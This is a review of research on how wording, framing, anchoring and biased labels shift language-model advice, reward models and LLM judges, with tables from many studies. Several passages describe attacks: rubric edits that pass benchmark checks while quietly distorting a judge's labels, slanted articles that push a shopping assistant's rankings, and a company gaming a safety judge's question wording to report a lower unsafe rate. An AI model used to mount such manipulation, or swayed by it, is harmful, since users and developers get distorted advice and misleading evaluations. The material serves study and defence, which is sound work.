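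A small advantage from style can change the outcome. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, a reward model scored a long, heavily formatted answer about an imaginary "autumn hormone" at −3.0312 and a short, correct answer at −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model prefers the false answer with a probability of only 50.4%, but a developer who kept the higher-scoring answer would still keep the false one.

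### When the people supplying preferences are inconsistent

If raters' choices depend on wording, a reward model can learn that dependence as though it were part of what people value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists framing, anchoring and order effects among the risks of human labelling, but the research it draws on is about recommender systems and consumer choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives more direct evidence that interface design can change the preferences people report, though its tasks involved sequences of decisions, not chatbot responses.

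*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of wording in an existing dataset where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

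Some of this variation has causes other than wording. In a second dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The harm dataset contains no repeated identical prompts, so it can't be used to measure how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same. There are also only three pairs, and the two reactor prompts differ somewhat in their stated aim. In a small follow-up survey with minor changes of wording, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores.

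Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Random inconsistency would mostly average out over many raters, but a systematic difference like this does not. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers say it is still unknown whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

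### How a majority bias can become a near-total one

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, studied how biased labels affect a model trained from them. They used 29 of the biases in Malberg and colleagues' tests, including anchoring, and paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one. They simulated the labels, setting how often the biased answer was preferred. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral 7B.

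| Labels favouring the biased answer | Least biased answer chosen after training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% |

Before this training, Mistral 7B chose the least biased answer 42.4% of the time. Training on evenly split labels changed that rate little, but when three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, the model almost stopped choosing the least biased one.

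The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain the sudden drop. If raters prefer the biased answer three times out of four, the reward model should score it ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1 higher than the other answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for producing the higher-scoring answer every time, even though raters sometimes preferred the other one. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would soften this effect.

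The experiment shows what consistently biased labels can do, but not how common such labels are. Most comparisons in real preference data are between whole responses to ordinary requests, and few of them may depend on anchoring or framing.

### Labels from a judge with an edited rubric

Developers increasingly replace human raters with LLM judges that follow a written rubric. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a rubric can pass the usual checks and still distort the judge's labels. They looked for rubric edits that maintained a judge's agreement with people on a benchmark but reduced it on another set of questions. For comparison, they also edited rubrics only to improve the benchmark result. The table shows how often the main judge, Qwen3 14B, agreed with human preferences on the questions outside the benchmark.

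| Test set | Original rubric | Edited only for the benchmark | Edited to cause a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The largest loss was 27.9 points, while agreement on the corresponding benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%. Deliberately harmful edits caused much smaller losses on the other three sets, from 4.6 to 9.5 points. Edits made only for the benchmark changed agreement by between −4.7 and +2.4 points, so ordinary revision is less risky.

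The shift also carried over into models trained on the labels. A separate judge preferred these models to ones trained on labels from the original rubric in only 40.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness. They did worse on benchmark questions too, even though the labelling judge's measured accuracy on those questions had not fallen. In one example, a model trained on labels from a rubric that favoured brevity gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have been more useful.

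The rubric is the same for both responses, but its effect doesn't cancel, because it changes which qualities count. This isn't a pure framing effect, because the edited rubrics set different priorities, whereas reversing a yes-or-no question leaves the judge's task the same. The researchers also trained the models directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The experiment is therefore evidence that distorted labels can affect a trained model, but not that reward models respond to gain and loss wording.

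### Gain-loss framing and anchoring in reward models

Researchers do not appear to have published a direct test of risky-choice framing or numerical anchoring in a reward model, or in people while they supply preference data for one. The idea that framing effects pass from people to reward models, and then to the models trained with them, is still an inference.

The closest test is of Jev, a commercial model that returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports that on the classic framing problem, Jev chose the sure option in 100% of runs under gain wording and 97% under loss wording. But the probability it gave the gamble was on average 34 points higher under loss wording. If a reward model behaved similarly, checking only which response it ranked first would miss most of the effect.

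In the anchoring test, Jev read the total of two dice before recommending a sentence of 3 to 9 months for shoplifting. It recommended an average of 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 after a 9, which gives an anchoring index of 0.05. Legal professionals in the original experiment had an index of about 0.42. But Jev is a decision model, not a reward model trained to score chatbot responses, so neither result can supply the missing evidence on reward models.

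If raters showed the usual human framing effect, training a model on their choices could amplify it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that exactly learned the shares from the 1999 meta-analysis (63% for the sure gain, 41% for the sure loss) would score the sure option 0.53 higher than the gamble under gain wording and 0.36 lower under loss wording. A model trained to get the highest score would then always choose the sure option under gain wording and always gamble under loss wording, widening the gap between the two wordings from 22 percentage points to 100.

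This explanation would fit both the large gaps in several conversational models and the stronger certainty effect that Itzhak and colleagues found in a GPT-3 successor trained with RLHF. Other explanations are possible, and this one requires preference data with enough choices of this kind. Researchers could test the middle step with little compute by using open reward models to score "choose the sure option" and "choose the gamble" under both wordings and checking whether the difference between the two scores changes.

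## Experiments on advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually choose their wording without thinking about it. A patient may know a treatment's success rate or its failure rate, and may ask whether to start the treatment or whether to avoid it. If the answer depends on these differences in wording, two patients in the same position can get different advice.

### The same odds as success or failure

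In the most direct test of this, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" under gain and loss wording. The researchers chose and edited 240 situations from 288 that GPT-5 had drafted, with 60 each from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights. They presented each situation with four different chances of success, from 20% to 80%.

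The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 matched comparisons, but it flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Flipped between "yes" and "no" | Rise in risk rating under loss wording (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
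| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini pulls the average up. For the other six models it is about 27%.

Loss wording made the advice more negative in at least 92% of the 2,153 changes. In 1,301 of them, the model answered "uncertain" under gain wording and "no" under loss wording. In another 681, it answered "yes" under gain wording and "uncertain" under loss wording.

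Zhang and colleagues' prompts describe one property of one action, its chance of success. This is attribute framing, in which a negative description makes the action less attractive. In the disease problem, loss wording makes people and models more willing to gamble. Both options there involve losses, and the gamble offers a chance of avoiding them. The same model could choose the riskier programme in an epidemic and advise against a risky investment, in both cases because of loss wording.

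Ordinary variation between runs explains only a small part of the changes. The researchers ran each conversational prompt three times. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while a gain-worded run and a loss-worded run disagreed in 34.3%.

Readers can notice the difference too. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses on five-point scales without knowing which wording produced which response. They rated the action as riskier (3.51 vs. 3.24) and the advice as more directive (3.55 vs. 3.23) under loss wording. They did not find the responses significantly more certain, although the models' ratings of their own confidence rose by 0.35 points on average.

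That rise in confidence depended on the odds. Loss wording raised the models' confidence by 0.79 points when the chance of success was 20%, but lowered it by 0.14 points when the chance was 80%. This would make sense if loss wording mostly turns "uncertain" into a firm "no" when the odds are poor, and a firm "yes" into "uncertain" when they are good.

### When "no" instead of "uncertain" matters

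How much these changes matter depends on what the person would do with an uncertain answer. Someone who will invest only after a clear "yes" keeps the money whether the model answers "uncertain" or "no". For this person, only changes into or out of "yes" count, and the published totals put those at 11% to 13% of comparisons. Someone who already wants to go ahead, and would stop only at a clear "no", would be affected in 20% to 22%. (The ranges reflect 129 less common changes that Zhang and colleagues don't break down.)

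The difference between "uncertain" and "no" also matters more when "no" stops a person from finding out more. In one prompt, the user's doctor has recommended a treatment for a chronic condition. The patient may return to the doctor with questions after an "uncertain", but may refuse the treatment after a "no". But when a settlement offer expires tomorrow, "uncertain" can have the same result as "no", because a person who hesitates loses the offer.

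Most of these prompts omit the size of the possible gain and loss, so "uncertain" is often the most defensible answer. If so, the main harm occurs when loss wording produces an unjustified "no" or gain wording produces an unjustified "yes".

### Surgery described by survival or by deaths

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024, NEJM AI) tested GPT-4 for ten biases using pairs of short medical cases. GPT-4 answered in the role of 500 invented clinicians with different specialties, experience and locations. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival statistics, but in only 12% when the case gave mortality statistics for the same operation.

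*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) compares GPT-4's gap of 63 percentage points with a gap of 34 points among physicians in earlier research on a similar case. This is another example of attribute framing. Survival and mortality figures can be stated without the word "not", so GPT-4 can't have produced the gap by overlooking a negation.

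The comparison with physicians is weaker than it seems, because one model, now old, simulated all 500 clinicians, and their invented characteristics made little difference to the results. The experiment is closer to asking one respondent 500 times. Gemini 1.0 Pro, also now old, showed no framing effect on the same case, and on some of the other tests its bias was in the opposite direction to people's.

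The swing is also hard to compare with Zhang and colleagues' 0.6%. GPT-4 wrote open-ended recommendations, and the researchers reported the share that recommended surgery. A change from recommending surgery to hesitating would count fully towards the swing, but Zhang and colleagues would have recorded it as a change to "uncertain".

Some other cases produced even larger differences. GPT-4 listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis every time when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. It rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of answers if the patient had died and in none if the patient had recovered. But it interpreted a screening test correctly about 94% of the time whether the disease was common or rare, though doctors often get this calculation wrong.

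### A preference for doing nothing

A question can also present the same outcome as something a person does or as something they allow. People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than equally harmful inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this bias in people and models in four studies.

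In the first experiment, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, more so than people did. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

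The models also looked more altruistic than people in the group problems, but much of this may come from the same preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job, which helps many others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

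In Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios, models leaned towards change on average, whereas people tend to keep the existing arrangement. So models' preference for inaction may be specific to questions with a moral side.

### A preference for "no"

In a question such as "Do you leave the call to help your roommate?", a "no" is also a choice to do nothing new. To tell the two tendencies apart, an experimenter has to vary both the question and the starting point. An example adapted from 404 Media shows how:

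| Starting point | Question | What "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Carry on with the call |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | Leave and help |
| With the roommate before the call | Do you go to the call? | Stay and help |
| With the roommate before the call | Do you stay to help? | Go to the call |

A model biased toward inaction advises ignoring the roommate during the call and helping before it, whichever question it gets. If the model is instead biased toward answering "no", its advice reverses whenever the question is reversed.

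Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies in a second study, with 474 people. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People showed no such tendency. The researchers replicated both results in a third study, with 491 people, using everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two forms of the question, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models, according to 404 Media.

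*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reused some of these dilemmas in a retest and found much larger effects in some newer models. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when "yes" meant endorsing it than when "no" did. The choice of word accounted for 70 of those points and the order of the answers for 21.

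However, the models' judgements appeared more stable than their one-word answers suggested. When the models stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it, the classifications agreed closely with their numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* also compares yes-or-no answers with ratings, and reports that the format affects models' judgements, with a consistent negative bias.

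People who ask for advice usually get several paragraphs, so they may see less of the "no" bias than these experiments suggest. But the free-text test showed the models both courses of action. A real user is more likely to ask about only one, as in "Should I leave?", and that wording could still affect a long answer.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings based on such tasks don't hold up. Cheung and colleagues' main results are less exposed to this problem because they recur across several models, ways of prompting and sets of dilemmas.

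### Is fine-tuning the source?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had tuned for chat showed strong preferences for inaction and for answering "no". The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that tuning models to be good chatbots probably causes both biases.

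The pretrained model alone would be weak evidence, because a model that barely follows the question has little chance to show a bias. Itzhak and colleagues' comparisons have the same problem. Centaur strengthens the case because it does answer such questions, and its results show that tuning in general can't be the cause. But Centaur was trained to imitate people in experiments, and people lacked the "no" bias, so its answers were likely to resemble theirs anyway. The comparison also covers only one family of models and doesn't separate instruction tuning from RLHF.

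Other results suggest that chat tuning is only part of the explanation. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) reports that many models answer "yes" more often when the question invites agreement, and that pretrained models already have some of these tendencies. Whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" also depends on the task. Llama 3.1 leaned towards "yes" when it graded text in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, so its chat tuning can't simply have taught it to answer "no".

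### Inaction in larger models

Cheung and colleagues used only 13 moral dilemmas. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first version asks whether to have the friend do it. The second asks whether to stop the friend, who is already about to do it. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second.

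| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The larger model in each open family was much more consistent, but the families differ so much that size alone predicts consistency poorly. For example, Qwen3.5 9B answered "no" to both questions slightly less often than Gemma 3 27B.

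Lee and colleagues treat every double "no" as omission bias, but "no" always means inaction in their questions. A model with only the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues describe would get the same result. Gemini 2.0 Flash's double "yes" answers are ambiguous in the same way. Rewriting half of the questions so that "yes" meant leaving things alone would distinguish a preference for action or inaction from a preference for "yes" or "no".

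The rates also overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher disagreed with itself. The average rate of double "no" answers was about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios they had written. They tested no people, so the results can't show whether larger models have become less biased than humans.

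### "He should" and "he should not"

A person can also ask a model to react to a proposal instead of answering a question. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each followed by a statement that someone should, or should not, take a particular action, and the models had to agree or disagree. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, but he could easily rob a store.

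A consistent respondent who agrees with one statement disagrees with the other, so the two rates of agreement should add up to 100%. Converting the published rates gives:

| Models | Agree that they should | Agree that they should not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| 8 US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| 4 models from Chinese developers | 37% | 79% | 116% |

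The small models mostly disagreed with both statements. The US models look nearly consistent on average, but not on every dilemma. In 40% of runs on the robbery case, they agreed that the repairman should rob the store, but in 98% they disagreed with the statement that he should not.

These models are unlikely to have approved of robbery almost every time. The instructions didn't say what "disagree" referred to, so a model could choose it to express disapproval of the robbery instead of the statement. The models also had to choose before giving their reasons. People who read a sample of the responses found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsing an action did not endorse it. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasoning opposed the action.

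With the human coding, estimated support for the proposed actions was 34% after "should" and 26% after "should not". This 8-point difference is much smaller than the swings in the raw answers, although an average over all the models can hide shifts in opposite directions. A more immediate problem for someone seeking advice is that the verdict contradicted the reasoning in 13% of the coded responses. In those cases, a reader who looked only at the verdict would misunderstand the argument below it.

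Elkins and Chun also used two statements that were more complicated. One was that the repairman should save his daughter even if it means robbing the store. These statements add a goal and a condition, so they change more than the word "not". Over all four statements, the answers from the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 shifted less than half as much as those from the version without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers shifted almost as much as those of the small open models, while GPT-5.1's and Gemini 3 Flash's shifted least.

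### Questions that suggest an answer

People often include a guess in their question. Someone who wants to sue a national chain may ask "Is this a consumer issue?" when the real difficulty is which court procedure to follow. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on such questions in law, medicine and finance. Specialists in each field set the correct answers, and the facts of each case stayed the same.

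On multiple-choice questions that suggested no answer, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time. Their accuracy was 70% to 90% when the question suggested the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one. Larger models depended less on the suggestion. When the suggestion came only from the question, the accuracy gap between helpful and misleading questions was about 50 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 6 points for the 70B version. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap fell from 60 points in the smallest model to 34 in the largest.

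"Is this a consumer issue?" and "Is this a courts issue?" have different correct answers, so these questions are not strictly rewordings of each other. A suggestion from a knowledgeable user is also evidence. But the case itself contained the information the models needed, and users who ask for help with a legal or medical problem are often the least able to guess well.

Kim and colleagues report that a misleading premise, given as background information, did far less harm than a misleading question. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because models answered neutral questions with a misleading premise correctly 67% to 85% of the time, more often than questions with no premise. A misleading premise shouldn't make a question easier, so these items probably differed in some other way.

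The most striking result is that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. But each case had more than 54 versions, and a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each one right would answer 54 correctly only about 6% of the time. The models' average accuracy on these questions was 52% to 61%, not far above guessing, so the result reflects poor performance as well as sensitivity to wording. The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

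The researchers tried similar wording on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4.1 mini. The robot completed 55% of its task on average after helpful instructions and 52% after misleading ones, a small difference compared with those in the text questions.

### The order of evidence in criminal cases

Advice can also depend on the order in which a model receives the facts. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), Bessis, Wills and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts and rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Each case had one part that suggested guilt and another that suggested innocence. The researchers reversed the order of the parts and sometimes asked for an interim rating between them.

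The order of the evidence clearly affected GPT-4o's final ratings. An interim rating also affected them, but in a different pattern than in people. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. The human data came from an earlier study of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training, who gave higher final ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. The models read an English translation, so language could explain some of the differences.

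Neither manipulation is framing as defined here, because the wording of the evidence stays the same. The interim rating resembles an anchor that the respondent produces, but anchors pull later judgements closer, while in people an interim rating can push them away. In earlier experiments with advertisements, people who had rated a negative item then rated a positive one more highly than people who had not. A legal office that has a model screen a file before a full review could therefore get a different final assessment from one that asks only once, and the direction of the difference is hard to predict from anchoring experiments.

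### Advice on public policy

None of these experiments asked a model to rank policies for an official or used officials as a comparison group. The closest case is one of Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, which Dolan describes as being about whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. The models were more likely than people to recommend keeping the existing law.

The disease problem and several of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios are choices between public programmes. Chandramouli and Gernand found mostly smaller framing gaps when models could read information cards. Those results are the better guide here because a ministry's briefing would normally include details such as costs and timing, although the cards favoured the sure option.

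The direction of the shift would depend on how an official asked the question. Suppose a job-training scheme has a 60% chance of reducing unemployment. If the official mentions only the 40% chance that it won't, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model will be less likely to recommend the scheme. If the official instead asks for a choice between a scheme that is certain to lose some jobs and one that might prevent any losses, loss wording may push the model towards the gamble rather than make it more cautious.

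A preference for inaction would favour whatever policy is already in force. A model with this preference would advise a government without a particular tax not to introduce it, and a government that already had the same tax to keep it. Unlike most framing effects, this could be partly reasonable, because changing a policy has downsides of its own. A fair experiment would have to state those downsides.

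Studies of people give little reason to assume that officials would do better. Physicians had a 34-point framing gap in the surgery case, and legal professionals are susceptible to the order of evidence. But neither result can be used to estimate the effect on officials, who often decide in groups and with advice from several sources. Elkins and Chun argue that when a committee relies on a model, an analyst's phrasing could determine the recommendation without anyone noticing. Their experiment tested only single models responding to moral dilemmas, so it doesn't show whether a committee would notice the problem.

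## Exploiting the effects and reducing them

If wording can change a model's answer, anyone who wants a particular answer has a reason to choose wording that favors it. They can do this without access to the model and without lying, because each version of the facts is true. Researchers have tested remedies ranging from rewriting a sentence to changing the network's internals, and some of the most obvious ones barely work.

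### Who could gain from choosing the wording

Sellers gain when a shopping assistant ranks their products higher, and they can often state the same fact in several ways. The audit in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) pairs "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 with one of 9.6 out of 10. If the ranking depends on which version appears, better copywriting can raise a product's rank.

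A job or grant applicant could gain in the same way when a model screens applications. The closest evidence is about adding facts rather than rewording them. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that naming a prestigious affiliation made models less accurate at reviewing academic papers, by up to 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Someone who needs another person's agreement can word a question to a model to favor the answer they want, then present that answer as independent advice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, when loss wording changed the advice, the advice almost always became more negative, so the asker can predict which way that wording is likely to shift the answer. A client or colleague who sees only the answer can't tell whether the opposite wording would have produced a different one.

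If a judge contradicts itself on some items, a company could make its model look safer by asking the judge both whether each response is safe and whether it is unsafe, then publishing the lower unsafe rate. Choosing the question before grading, or publishing both rates, would prevent this.

### Slanted articles and product rankings

Shopping assistants often rely on comparison articles that they find on the web. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud, 2026) introduced FramingBench to test whether the slant of such an article determines which product a model recommends. The benchmark applies 19 influence techniques from communication and advertising research to articles in ten consumer domains, without changing the products' specifications, and measures how the rankings of seven models change.

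All seven models, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude Sonnet model, changed their rankings. The most effective of the 19 techniques put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. How large an effect that is depends on the number of competing products, since chance alone would put a given product first half the time in a list of two and a tenth of the time in a list of ten.

This is framing in a broader sense than rewording, because an article can leave a product's specifications unchanged and still add praise. Praise from an honest reviewer is some evidence that the product is good, but a user who asks an assistant to compare products presumably wants more than the article writer's favourite.

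Alhamoud concludes that human persuasion techniques carry over reliably to models, but other results are less uniform. In *Bias Beware* (2025), models were more likely to recommend a product when there were signs that other people had bought it, but less likely when it was described as scarce or exclusive, although advertisers use scarcity and exclusivity to attract people.

*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* found that standard defences against prompt injection (commands hidden in text that a model reads) and other adversarial attacks were largely ineffective. This makes sense, because a slanted article need not contain any command for a filter to find. Cleaning up the document before the model ranks the products worked better, as did having users state the criteria that matter to them. Cleaning adds a processing step and could remove useful information along with the slant. Stating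 criteria adds almost no work, but users have to know what they want.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studied assistants that promote sponsors' products. A short request for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in open models and to zero in every OpenAI model tested. The study concerns advertising rather than framing, but the request also works by letting the user set the terms of the comparison. It helps only people who know to ask, and it does little for someone in financial distress who accepts a harmful offer on the spot.

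### Remedies that change only the prompt

The cheapest remedies add or rewrite a few sentences. The table gives the main result for each. Some costs are given in tokens, the word fragments that providers count when they charge for using a model.

| Remedy | Study | Measure | Before | After | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the odds in one standard sentence | Zhang and colleagues | Recommendations that change with the wording | 34.2% | 6.7% | Rewriting each question |
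| Tell the model to work out both probabilities | Zhang and colleagues | Same | 34.2% | 22.8% | A short instruction |
| Warn a judge to disregard earlier scores | Kapetanovic and colleagues | Drop in score when the prompt includes an earlier low one | 0.43 | 0.46 | 6% more tokens |
| Make a judge reason through each criterion | Kapetanovic and colleagues | Same | 0.43 | 0.63 | 18% more tokens |
| Ask the model to reflect on its answer | Lou and Sun | GPT-4's average shift, divided by the distance between the anchors | 0.88 | 0.87 | Extra reasoning |

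The measures differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

### Restating the odds

Zhang and colleagues tested their remedies on 32 situations they had set aside, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most successful remedy removes the difference in wording before the model sees it. Whether the original prompt mentions a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, the model sees the same sentence, which states both figures.

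The two prompts are then identical, so any remaining disagreement must be ordinary variation between runs. Recommendations still changed in 6.7% of cases, about the same as the 7.1% between repeated runs of one conversational prompt. The difference in average risk ratings fell from 0.36 points to almost zero.

The result was therefore close to guaranteed, but it is still useful to developers whose software can do the rewriting. Rewriting was easy in the experiment because each prompt had a single slot for the probability, but real users may write that a treatment "usually works", or give the success rate of one option and the complication rate of another. The standard sentence also always put success first. If the order of the two figures affects the advice, every user's advice would be biased in the same direction.

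Telling the model to work out both probabilities is a better test of whether it can correct for framing, because the two prompts still differ. This instruction removed about a third of the changes. The model also had to say what information was missing, which is sensible for prompts that omit the size of the possible gain or loss.

DeKay found that in people, too, giving both halves of each outcome cuts the framing gap by more than half. Information cards may have helped Chandramouli and Gernand's models for the same reason.

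Consistent advice can still be bad advice, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning for judges

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to a GPT-4.1 judge's prompt, using one summary. One was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and any sign that the text was a revision. The other was a requirement to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring.

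The warning raised all the scores by about the same amount and did not reduce the drop that followed an earlier rejection. With the plain prompt, the average score was 4.25 without an earlier score and 3.82 after a rejection. With the warning, the averages were 4.50 and 4.04. A developer who compared only the scores given after a rejection would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

The warning did stop GPT-4.1 from following the earlier score, which it had done with the plain prompt, but the model still marked the summary down when the prompt included a history of rejection. Step-by-step reasoning strengthened the link between the earlier score and the new one, from 0.27 to 0.51 points for each extra point in the earlier score, perhaps because a longer answer gives the model more chances to use the earlier score.

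The same two additions had different effects on the 441 compliance cases, where the prompt could include a wrong label. The totals below combine the published results for cases the old classifier got right and cases it got wrong.

| Prompt | Correct with no label | Correct with a wrong label | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 215 (49%) | 175 (40%) | 40 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 231 (52%) | 187 (42%) | 44 |
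| Warning | 229 (52%) | 213 (48%) | 16 |

Here the warning removed more than half the damage. On the cases the classifier originally got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74% whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge a little overall but did not protect it from wrong labels.

One possible explanation for both results is that the warning stops a judge from copying a specific earlier answer but doesn't stop it from becoming stricter about work that someone has already rejected. A wrong label causes copying, while a low score can cause both copying and strictness. But each experiment used only one model, and the scoring experiment used only one text, so developers would need to test the warning on their own tasks.

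Leaving out the earlier verdict is simpler. When no verdict was shown, even the judge with the plain prompt got slightly more cases right than the warned judge did when shown a wrong verdict.

### A second number beside the first

Lou and Sun tested five strategies on the 12 forecasting questions whose anchors were other players' predictions. Four of them told the model to reason step by step, to state general principles before answering, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on its answer and correct it. None of these four helped. Without these strategies, GPT-4's answers had moved by 0.88 of the distance between the low and high anchors, and with them the average was between 0.87 and 0.92.

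The remaining strategy put both predictions in the same prompt. It worked best on the Ottawa temperature question. GPT-4's answer had moved almost all the way to whichever prediction it saw alone, but when it saw both, it answered 68.5 degrees, close to its unanchored answer of 68. In all eight questions where the unanchored answer lay between the two predictions, the answer with both was close to the unanchored one.

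In the other four, both predictions were on the same side of the unanchored answer, and adding the second didn't bring the answer back toward it. On one question, GPT-4 answered 6 without an anchor. It averaged 9.0 after seeing one prediction and 11.7 after seeing the other, and it answered 10 after seeing both. Collecting more opinions therefore protects a forecast only if their errors point in different directions. A team would gain little by asking three people who had all read the same optimistic report.

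Returning to the unanchored answer also isn't the same as being right, since the model may have copied that answer from the prompt.

### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues added one sentence to their prompts, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility. Across 12 models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, which the researchers call a modest improvement. Human-like answers often made up more than half of responses to preference questions, so most of the bias remained.

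More detailed help did not work better. On three questions based on prospect theory, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no benefit. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by about 29 points and increased human-like answers by about 20.

Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information interferes. Bose found that naming the experiment can produce a large framing gap, which suggests another explanation. A summary of prospect theory describes how people usually answer, and the model may follow that description more than the instruction to avoid answering that way.

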